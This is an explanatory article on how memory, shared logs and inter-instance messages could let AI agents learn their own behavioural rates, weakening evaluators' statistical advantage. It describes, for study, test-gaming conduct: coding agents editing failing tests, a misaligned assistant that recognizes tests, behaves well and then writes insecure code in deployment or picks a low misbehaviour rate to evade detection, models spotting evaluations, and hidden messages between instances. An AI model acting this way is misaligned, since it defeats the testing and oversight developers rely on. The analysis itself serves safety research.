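# How memory, shared logs and messages between instances let AI agents observe their own behavior

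## What one run of a model can see of its own behavior

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do software agents that write code or operate a browser. Developers, outside evaluators and auditors judge a model largely by running it many times and counting how often it behaves in certain ways. During any one run, the model can observe only that run. This difference is part of what makes safety testing effective, and it may shrink when agents can keep or share records of other runs.

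### Weights, context, instance and agent

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog that a model first learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue. Later stages of training turn this predictor into an assistant. After that, the weights stay fixed during ordinary conversations and change only if the developer trains the model again.

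In one *forward pass*, the network takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

The *context* is everything the model can read at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools, and any notes that the surrounding software has fetched. An *instance* is one running copy of the model with its own context. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) distinguishes this running process and its live context from the weights, which are a particular array of trained parameters. The same weights can run on many machines at once. By default, these instances share only their weights,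 so what one instance reads or does does not appear in another's context.

An *agent* is a model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and a working loop. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that retain information, describes the usual cycle: the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, answers or acts, and then resets. The reset discards what the agent observed, which tool results it trusted and which plans it dropped, so the agent is stateless between tasks by design. This makes it easier to show that the agent is safe, because the argument only has to cover a single run and show that the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run is a *trajectory*.

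### A disposition is a rate

Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits a failing test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. One trajectory shows whether the agent did this on one occasion. A developer deciding on a release needs to know the agent's *disposition*, meaning how often it does this.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability *p(x)* as the chance that an output drawn at random from the model's distribution for input *x* shows a given behavior. The model's disposition over a stated set of inputs can then be defined exactly as the average of *p(x)* over that set, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

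The definition of a behavior's rate should include the set of inputs, because the rate depends on them. An agent might edit the test in 1 of 1,000 routine jobs and in 1 of 10 jobs where no honest solution exists, and both figures would be correct. Partly for this reason, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to the usual practice of reporting a single aggregate rate. They use *propensity* to mean a systematic tendency to produce a behavior, as distinct from the capability to do so, and warn that an aggregate rate can confuse the two when the test items vary in difficulty. They instead treat propensity as a hidden quantity on a scale and give each task a band within which the agent succeeds. For instance, an agent with too little or too much risk aversion for a task would fail it. The plain rate is cruder, but most assessors use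 it, and it is usable as long as they state the inputs.

Estimating such a probability takes many trials, because each one yields only a 0 or a 1, as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work on risk models in banking and insurance, give a procedure in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task *N* times, each time in a new client instance with no previous context, and use the share of runs that produced each response as the estimate of its probability. A single response is, in their words, "one realization of a random variable". They treat the runs as independent, though they concede that an outsider cannot verify this for a closed model reached over the internet.

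If the coding agent edits the test in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* runs includes such an edit is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*.

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one edited test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

An assessor with 3,000 runs will probably catch the behavior, even though the instance in any one run has only a 0.1% chance of exhibiting it. When the probability varies between inputs, Jones and colleagues use the general form of the same expression, which multiplies together each input's chance of *not* producing the behavior and subtracts the product from 1.

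Detecting a behavior takes fewer runs than measuring its rate. If a model edits a test in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the assessor should expect three cases in 3,000 runs but could easily see one or five, so the estimated rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Reducing the standard error to about 10% of the rate takes roughly 100 occurrences, or about 100,000 runs. If none of the 3,000 runs contains an edited test, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At the same confidence, a single run without an edited test rules out only rates above 95%. An instance that does edit the test can infer little more about the rate, since it cannot tell whether its model does this once in a thousand runs or every time.

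Assessors also have a limited number of runs. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate *p(x)* for each query in a small set, measure how the highest values grow as the set grows, and extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method requires the probabilities of many queries, which a single instance doesn't have.

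The choice of inputs matters as much as the number of runs, because a model's answers often vary far less on one prompt than across prompts. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered opinion questions in the role of various personas, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57 of 100 pairings it gave the same answer every time. One run on such an input shows nearly everything about how the model responds to it, but very little about the model's average behavior across inputs. A rate of 1 in 1,000 can therefore mean that every job has a 0.1% chance of an edited test, or that one job in a thousand always produces one. If jobs are drawn at random, the figures in the table hold in both cases. But in the second case, an assessor who repeats one job 3,000 times would almost certainly miss the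 behavior, because 999 in 1,000 jobs never produce it.

### Single-context blindness

*Single-context blindness* is an instance's inability to observe its model's dispositions, because it sees only its own run. A model can still have information about itself that no instance has observed, because training can leave that information in the weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers finetuned models on an unstated policy, such as writing insecure code, and the models could afterwards state that their code was insecure.

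*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' descriptions of their own tendencies predicted their behavior poorly. Blandfort and Pawar interpret this result as a difference in what a forward pass contains. A property of the answer to one prompt is present in the forward pass that produces the answer, so training can connect a report to it. In their view, a rate across many contexts exists only as the policy in the weights and "is represented in no single forward pass". They do not claim to have shown this mechanism, and they leave open whether some form of introspection on internal activations could tell a model more about its tendencies.

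Researchers already use a model's inability to see other context windows as an experimental control. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models made choices in one context window and reported in another how much weight they had given each feature of the options. If both had happened in the same window, a model could have inferred its priorities from its earlier choices, so a correct report would not have been evidence of introspection.

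An agent that makes several hundred decisions in one long session can look back and count how often it made each choice. But those decisions are a poor sample of what the model does elsewhere, because they share one task and one set of instructions, and each influenced the ones after it. A model can also reason about how it behaves across many conversations without observing them. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to treat its response as something closer to a policy than to an individual choice. This exercise may well improve the response, but it doesn't show Claude how other instances actually replied.

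Single-context blindness is different from an instance's lack of access to its own weights, though the two are easy to confuse. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's procedure needs only responses, so assessors can measure a model's dispositions without access to its weights. Even someone with a complete copy of the weights would generally still have to run the model to find out how often it edits tests.

An agent may also not know whether a run is a test, but the current context may contain clues, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An agent could recognize every test it meets and still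 not know how often it behaves in a given way. Blandfort and Pawar caution that the near-zero rates of some leading models may reflect detection of the test rather than disposition, in which case assessors can learn little about ordinary use from 3,000 clean runs.

A model's written reasoning is *unfaithful* when it leaves out what drove the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Unfaithfulness is a flaw in the explanation of a single answer. Even a coding agent that explained completely and candidly why it edited this test would have nothing to report about the other 999 runs.

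### The argument in four premises

The concern that memory and communication between instances could weaken assessors' position rests on four premises:

1. An instance cannot observe a disposition of its model from within one run.
2. Assessors' advantage over the model rests partly on observing its dispositions.
3. A *behavioral record*, meaning any stored account of what the model did in earlier or parallel runs, can give an agent the same information.
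4. The agent can recognize the record as its own model's, interpret it and act on it.

If all four hold, an agent with a good enough record is no longer blind in this sense, and assessors lose part of what distinguished them from the agent. Otherwise, the argument fails, at least for that agent and that record.

One run cannot reveal a model's disposition when the behavior is rare or when the disposition is an average over varied inputs, as simple arithmetic shows. This argument is weaker for a behavior that occurs almost every time, because one run is then representative, although the instance cannot verify that it is.

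Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, gives Anthropic's "visibility into patterns across many interactions" as one reason for Claude to follow the company's specific guidelines. It adds that individual conversations may not reveal such patterns, and warns that manipulation can be hard to detect from within a single conversation. Seeing many runs is only part of assessors' advantage, because they also choose the inputs, repeat a situation with one detail changed, and can often examine the model's internal activations or retrain it. Obtaining a log of past runs doesn't give an agent any of these abilities.

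In the coding example, an agent that knew about the 1-in-1,000 edits could check its work for them or report them to its developer. An agent trying to pass its evaluations could look for the circumstances in which the edits occur and be more careful when it suspected it was being watched. Without a record, an agent cannot tell whether the assessors' statistics already include the behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to retrieve its own behavioral record could describe itself accurately without any introspective mechanism. This depends heavily on the record. It would have to be large, since a log of 20 runs has only a 2% chance of containing even one instance of a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs. It would also have to include uneventful runs, because an agent that takes notes only when something goes wrong can't tell how often it fails. Ding and colleagues observe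 that consolidating memory can delete precise details while leaving a summary that still scores well on tests of recall. A record from before the model's last round of training may also no longer describe its behavior accurately.

Recognition, the first ability in premise 4, requires *self-attribution*, the agent's judgment that a record describes its own model's behavior. Hao and Ho asked five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about a second deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences. Before finetuning, fewer than 1% of responses identified that deployment as the model itself. Hao and Ho then finetuned the models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. The share rose to 70% when the statements identified "I" with the weights, and was 0% when they identified it with one running process. So whether a model identifies with a copy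 depends a great deal on training.

That default is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because an agent that denies a copy is itself can still use the record. It only needs to infer that a system with the same weights tends to do the same things.

Interpreting the record is probably the smallest obstacle, and the agent has no advantage in doing it, since an outside analyst with the same record did at least as well in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. Acting on the record is harder because the agent has to connect how often it did something in the past with the choice it faces now. It loses its context when the run ends, so the next instance has to make that connection again unless the agent writes it down too.

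### Four channels

A record of behavior can reach an instance in several ways. *Persistent memory* consists of notes or files that an agent writes in one session and retrieves in a later one. *Reread trajectories* are logs of past runs that the scaffold or the agent loads into the current context. *Shared boards* are message boards, common files or joint workspaces where one instance posts information that others can read, sometimes while all of them are still running. *Hidden messages* are information that an instance encodes in ordinary-looking output so that another instance can recover it while human readers overlook it.

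An agent may use any of these channels for harmless purposes. Ding and colleagues mention a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks, a support agent that handles one customer's case over many sessions, and a group of agents that share a workspace. Retained information saves these agents from repeating work and lets them adapt without retraining. Even a message that outsiders cannot follow may just be shorthand. But safety reasoning can no longer consider each episode in isolation, because what an agent stored last month can influence what it does today.

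Most of the information in memory, shared logs and messages is not about an agent's dispositions. A note that the test suite needs a running database is about the task. A note that the grader compares only the final output is about the test, and an agent could exploit it without knowing anything about its own habits. A note that the agent edited the test in 12 of its last 400 runs is information about a disposition, provided that someone checked all 400 runs.

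## What memory is worth to an agent that forgets

An agent that resets after every task can follow the same good plan each time, but it cannot adjust the plan to what it has already done. Game theorists call this condition *imperfect recall*, which means that a player has lost information by the time it makes its next decision. Their models quantify how much worse a player does when it forgets, and they include cases in which memory is worth nothing or even does harm.

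### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

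A driver with a working memory continues at the first intersection, leaves at the second and gets 4. The forgetful driver has to use one rule at both. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each intersection. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

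4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, and the payoff there is 4/3.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always leave | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 |
| Toss a coin at each intersection | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Remember, and leave at the second exit | 4 |

Randomizing helps only because the same decision comes up twice without the driver noticing, a condition Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*. They prove that a player who isn't absentminded has a fixed plan that does at least as well as any random one.

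The example became famous for a puzzle about whether the driver's best choice depends on when he decides. Suppose he has planned always to continue. On reaching an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to have an expected payoff of 2 (half of 4), which is more than the 1 he gets from his plan. Yet he has learned nothing since the bar, where he already knew that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein regard this as a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. At least with the best random plan, the driver has no reason to change his mind at an intersection if he treats his behavior at the other one as fixed. He should then believe that he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and leaving and continuing both have an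 expected payoff of 8/5.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external aid for tracking which intersections he has passed. Marking the dashboard when he reaches the first one would triple his payoff, and persistent memory gives an AI agent a similar aid. They also describe an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the forgetful player is an organization whose agents share the same interests and follow the same instructions but act at different moments. Instances of one model can fit this description closely.

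The driver is in one respect better off than such an instance, which may lack both a record of what it has done and knowledge of its own disposition. He chose the probability 2/3 himself, so he knows his disposition and lacks only a record of what he has done tonight.

### One hundred runs and one reminder

Suppose a clinic's software starts 100 runs of an agent, and together they must send a patient exactly one appointment reminder. All the runs have the same instructions, and none can see what the others do. Without randomness, either all send a reminder or none does. If each instead sends one with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one reminder is 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99, which is highest at *p* = 1/100.

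| Reminders sent | Separate runs, each sending with probability 1/100 | Runs with a shared flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 37.0% | 100% |
| Two or more | 26.4% | 0% |

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, posed the same problem with a prize of a billion dollars. Twenty people who cannot contact one another may each send a telegram, and the prize is paid only if exactly one telegram arrives. He found that each should send with probability 1/20, and that as the group grows the chance of success approaches 1/*e*, just under 37%.

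The shared flag is a single stored value that starts as "not sent". Each run checks it, and a run that finds "not sent" changes it to "sent" and sends the reminder. The software has to check and change the flag in one indivisible step, because otherwise two runs could both find "not sent" and both send the reminder. With this step, exactly one reminder goes out as long as the run that changes the flag succeeds in sending it.

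Instances without memory can therefore control how often they act on average, but they need a shared record to control the exact number of times. The record matters most when that number is small. If each of 100 separate runs has a 1% chance of sending a reminder, they send one on average, with a standard deviation of about one. Under the same rule, 10,000 runs send 100 on average and will usually send between 80 and 120, which may be close enough. An instruction that depends on an exact total, such as "stop after three attempts", needs a record however many runs there are.

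Acting at a fixed rate is an ability that a model could lack. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can take an action at a very low target rate across separate runs.

The flag is a very small behavioral record. It shows a later run that an earlier one has sent the reminder, which is information about the task rather than about how the model tends to behave.

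### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver, this ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, which is 3. For the reminder task, it is about 2.7 if success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.

Under this definition, the player regains only what it once knew. In one example from Berker and colleagues, a player earns 2/3 without memory and 3/2 with it. The player would earn 2 if it also learned the result of a random event it never observed, but they exclude this gain because it comes from new information. The same distinction applies to a memory file, which may contain an agent's own old observations or facts that someone else added.

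For a single player who plays optimally, the ratio is never below 1, since the player can always ignore what it remembers. It has no upper limit. Berker and colleagues prove that the whole loss comes from two sources, absentmindedness and chance events, and they illustrate each with a forgetful character:

- Lenny must choose left for the first half of *n* rounds and right for the second half, and his memory resets after every round. With memory he succeeds every time. Without it, he can do no better than choose at random, and he succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*), or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds.
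- Dory sees a random event with *n* equally likely outcomes and has to name the outcome twice. By the second time she has forgotten it, so her chance of success is 1/*n*.

Memory is worth nothing to an optimal player who meets each decision at most once in a task where no random event affects the outcome, because a plan written in advance can cover everything. Much of the routine work agents do isn't like this, because it involves repeating similar steps and depends on results that nobody could predict.

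The same theory covers communication. Berker and colleagues note that a team facing an adversary can be treated as one player with imperfect recall, and that better communication within the team amounts to better recall. A message board shared by simultaneous runs can therefore serve the same function as memory carried between successive runs.

With more than one player, recall can hurt everyone, including the player who gains it. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to try Bobble, an investment bot with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it behaves, it gains access to her money and can either invest it for her or take it. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over has reason to behave at both stages, because it might still be in the trial. Alice can foresee this, so she trusts the bot and both profit. A bot with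 perfect recall would behave during the trial and then take the money, so Alice, expecting this, doesn't try it. Berker and colleagues prove that the loss from recall can be arbitrarily large for both players.

### Testing as a game

Alice's free trial resembles a safety test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives safety testing as one reason to design agents that forget. Another is privacy, since an agent that handles medical records might have to delete what it knows about patients it found unsuitable.

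Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) model AI testing in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. In their model, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI, then decides whether to deploy a second copy in the real world. If the AI cannot tell the two situations apart, the deployed copy is like a player who cannot recall having passed the test.

In one worked example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 jobs only if it never writes insecure code during testing. Suppose the assistant is misaligned and values only insecure code that reaches deployment. If it can recognize tests, it writes secure code in all of them, passes, and then writes insecure code in all 10,000 jobs, so the company can't learn from the tests how it will behave in deployment.

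If the assistant cannot tell tests from jobs, it has to use the same probability *q* of writing insecure code in both. Its expected payoff, 10,000*q*(1 − *q*)^1000, has the same form as the chance of exactly one reminder and is highest when *q* is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the company catches the assistant about 63% of the time. If the assistant passes, it writes insecure code in about 10 of the 10,000 jobs. Averaged over both outcomes, it writes fewer than four insecure programs, compared with 10,000 for an assistant that recognizes tests.

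Memory could move an assistant from the second case toward the first. An assistant that remembered its earlier runs and knew how many tests the company used could work out when testing had ended. This would be information about the test, not about its own tendencies.

The effect of partial clues depends on whether they appear more often in tests or in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of which one it is in and otherwise sees nothing useful. If deployment usually provides such evidence, a misaligned AI can behave well until the evidence appears, and adding more tests makes no difference. If tests provide it more often than deployment does, the absence of evidence suggests deployment, so the AI may misbehave in a realistic test and be caught.

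These are illustrations in a position paper, and Kovařík and colleagues call their conclusions informal takeaways. They warn against inferring that enough tests can make harm arbitrarily small, because a real AI might cause harm in ways that no evaluator detects. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) gives formal results for a closely related model. If a developer commits in advance to a testing procedure and keeps the AI from knowing whether a task is real, running more tests can screen out a misaligned AI or discipline its behavior as effectively as the developer wants. Without that commitment, the developer can still screen, but testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

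### Coordination by reasoning alike

One objection is that identical copies may not need a shared record. If they have the same weights and face the same situation, each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion it does. Hofstadter made this argument about people. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating, and he held that rational players in symmetric positions should also reach the same decision. He tested this by inviting 20 friends to a game in which each would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. His friends reasoned differently from one another, which copies of one model are less likely to do.

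The objection has good support when the task is to make the *same* choice. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by picking the same option without communicating. The models often matched or outperformed humans, although humans did clearly better on one of the two main question sets, where some answers depended on subtle cultural cues. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes reduced agreement.

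The reminder task requires the copies to make *different* choices, and their similarity is an obstacle to this. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) give an example with two identical self-driving taxis in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they make the same trip. If they must follow the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing its strategy alone. To earn 2 reliably, they need something that assigns them different roles.

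Computer scientists call the general problem *leader election*, in which exactly one of many machines must become the leader. Identical machines without identifying numbers cannot guarantee this by any fixed rule, because they would all do the same thing. If they choose at random, they succeed about 37% of the time, as in the reminder task. *Sublinear Bounds for Randomized Leader Election* (Kutten, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2012) proves that beating 37% by any fixed margin requires a number of messages that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of machines, however well the machines reason. This requirement is modest, and the paper gives a method that almost always succeeds with only slightly more messages.

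Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, observed the same difficulty in language models. Five copies of a model sat around a virtual table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needed two forks to eat. If all five picked up the fork on their left at once, they deadlocked and none could eat. Without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, the lowest and highest rates among five models released in 2025. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%, though with 20 to 30 episodes per condition, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

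Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87%, while three rounds brought it to zero across 20 episodes. Memory of earlier steps had no detectable effect on its own. A likely reason is that copies that remember similar histories still reason alike. The reminder flag, by contrast, changes as soon as one run claims it, so later runs read something different.

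Instructions can also make copies act differently, without a channel. Deadlock also fell to zero when the prompt told even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left. The clinic could likewise coordinate its runs in advance, without a flag, by numbering them from 1 to 100 and instructing only run 1 to send the reminder.

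## How well models know their own tendencies, with and without a record

A language model acquired its tendencies in training and may know much less about them than the absent-minded driver, who chose his own probability, knows about his. Researchers can test this by asking a model how often it would do something and comparing its answer with how often it does. They can then show the model a record of its behavior and see whether its answers improve.

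### Predicted and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar ran such a test between June and August 2026, using nine behavioral evaluations. They divided each evaluation into *conditions* and measured a rate for each. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice question and a simulated user then insists on a different answer. A condition is one academic subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The other evaluations cover:

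- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- blackmail and similar acts in staged scenarios
- breaking an airline's policy for an insistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human

The test had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off.

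Each method predicted one rate per condition, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, while 0 means they have no linear relationship. A model that gives the same answer for every condition scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this for sycophancy, predicting that it would never give in on any subject.

A positive correlation alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model could do fairly well by describing a typical AI assistant. The controls therefore replace the model's prediction about itself. One changes "you" in the question to "capable AI agents in general". Another gives the same information to an analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, that was not one of the models tested. A third uses other models' predictions about themselves.

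| Information given | Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured history | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured history | Outside analyst, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
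| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | +0.53 |

Giving the models more information improved their predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. With the exact items, the two questions worked about equally well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's answers also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own, with correlations of +0.25 and +0.27. The +0.24 is less than a third of what a perfect predictor could have achieved given the measurement noise.

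Models gave different estimates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description put their own rates 15 percentage points lower, and models given the exact items put them 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they put their own rates higher. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says it would not do something.

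If all models behave alike, a model has little to know about itself beyond what is true of the typical assistant. To test whether they do, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to that model. They calculated this share as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for different models, but it reaches about 0.97 on the agentic policy evaluations. Plain self-report failed there too, with a correlation of +0.01 with how often the airline agent broke policy, although that evaluation had only seven test conditions.

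Models might also know their rates and decline to state them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many it would engage in, so it never admits to any particular one. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior reveals the rate. The technique produced no usable signal in the six smaller models. Rewriting the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, stopped one model's denials on one evaluation but did not work on the others. These checks make concealment a less likely general explanation, though Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

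Their explanation is that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than the smaller models', though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### What the model's own history adds

The "history" in these tests was a set of measured rates for other conditions in the same evaluation. For example, a model might see how often it had given in on questions about some subjects, then predict the rate for another subject. This is a much better record than most agents could assemble from their own logs, because someone had already chosen the situations, repeated them and counted the results. Yet seeing this history raised the correlation only from +0.04 to +0.19.

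The outside analyst might have scored +0.28 simply because it is a better forecaster, so that result alone doesn't show that a model lacks an advantage in reading its own record. To hold the reader's skill fixed, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six on five evaluations. The correlation averaged +0.24 when models read their own history and +0.25 when they read another model's.

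Telling the model whose history it was reading made no difference either. So an agent can forecast behavior from a record without regarding the record as its own, but it must know that the record came from the same weights before it can apply the forecast to itself.

A log of real work contains the whole interaction, so an agent with enough logs could count what happened instead of forecasting it. These tests do not capture that advantage. In Blandfort and Pawar's agentic evaluations, even a model shown the exact item saw only the opening state and had to imagine the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answer about a described scenario may not carry over to an agent built on the same model, because the agent receives long, messy inputs instead of a short summary, acts through tools instead of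 choosing from a list, and sees the results of its actions. They call their case preliminary and the question open.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that retrieval could substitute for introspection. Their experiments only partly support this, because the useful signal came from the record but no model searched a store of its own past runs.

### Training on a record changes the behavior

A developer could also try to train the record into a model's weights. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four open-weight models on their own measured behavior. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's measured rate. They tested the models on categories of question that were not in the training data.

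The score was based on the *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when affirming it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This gap varies widely between models, so predicting it requires information about the particular model. Training raised the correlation between predicted and measured gaps from +0.76 to about +0.95 for Gemma 4 31B, and from −0.17 to about +0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

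But the training also changed the gaps. Finetuning a model on a record of its behavior produces a new model that behaves differently, so the new model has learned facts about the old one. Blandfort and Pawar call this a *fixed-point problem*, because the record is true of the trained model only if the training leaves the recorded behavior unchanged. Gemma was close to a fixed point after one round, with its gaps changing by an average of 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B's gaps changed by 0.27, and Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it "used to be".

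The natural fix is to measure the new model's behavior, train again, and repeat until the record matches it. This process isn't guaranteed to converge, and Blandfort and Pawar report only single rounds.

Changes in behavior can also make self-knowledge look better than it is. After finetuning, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41. A predictor that used only other models' behavior also improved by 0.12, because finetuning had made Gemma more like them. The difference, 0.29, is the better estimate of what Gemma learned about itself. The corresponding difference was positive for all four models, but the gains did not extend consistently to sycophancy or exam accuracy.

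The problem may be small when training changes the model only slightly. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about their own behavior. In most cases, they took the correct answers from the model as it was before training. In one comparison, they periodically measured the behavior again and updated the answers, but this made no significant difference to performance.

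### Reading a record may change it too

Reading a record does not change an agent's weights, so it avoids this problem. But it does change the agent's context, and the behavior rate *p(x)* depends on the whole input. A log *R* compiled from runs without a record estimates *p(x)*, the rate for an agent that has not read the log. An agent that has read it acts according to *p(x, R)*, which may be different.

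Blandfort and Pawar did not measure behavior with the history in the context, so their results cannot show how much the history changes behavior. Other experiments show that information about past behavior can change what a model does next, although none was designed to test the fixed-point problem.

In the closest case, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026, *LUCID*) had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound, and it was too strict. They then added a summary of its errors to the prompt, including that it had approved 83.1% of steps when the correct figure was 91.3%, and told it to be less conservative on the kinds of step it most often marked down. On 1,000 new steps, the gap between its approval rate and that of human experts fell from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. The 83.1% figure was therefore no longer accurate once it was in the model's prompt.

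Besides the record, the prompt gave the target and an instruction, so a bare log might have had less effect. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that the feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient but no better at distinguishing good steps from bad ones. When they gave GPT-5-mini's error summary to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.5%, so here too the information helped a model other than the one it described.

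In *B-score* (2025), Vo, Taesiri and colleagues asked older models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in a single one where the model's only record was its previous answers. Asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit about 10% of the time in the single conversation. It could have done this without recognizing its bias, simply by avoiding digits it had recently used. When the question asked for an opinion instead of a random choice, the share of the most common answer fell only from 89% to 68%.

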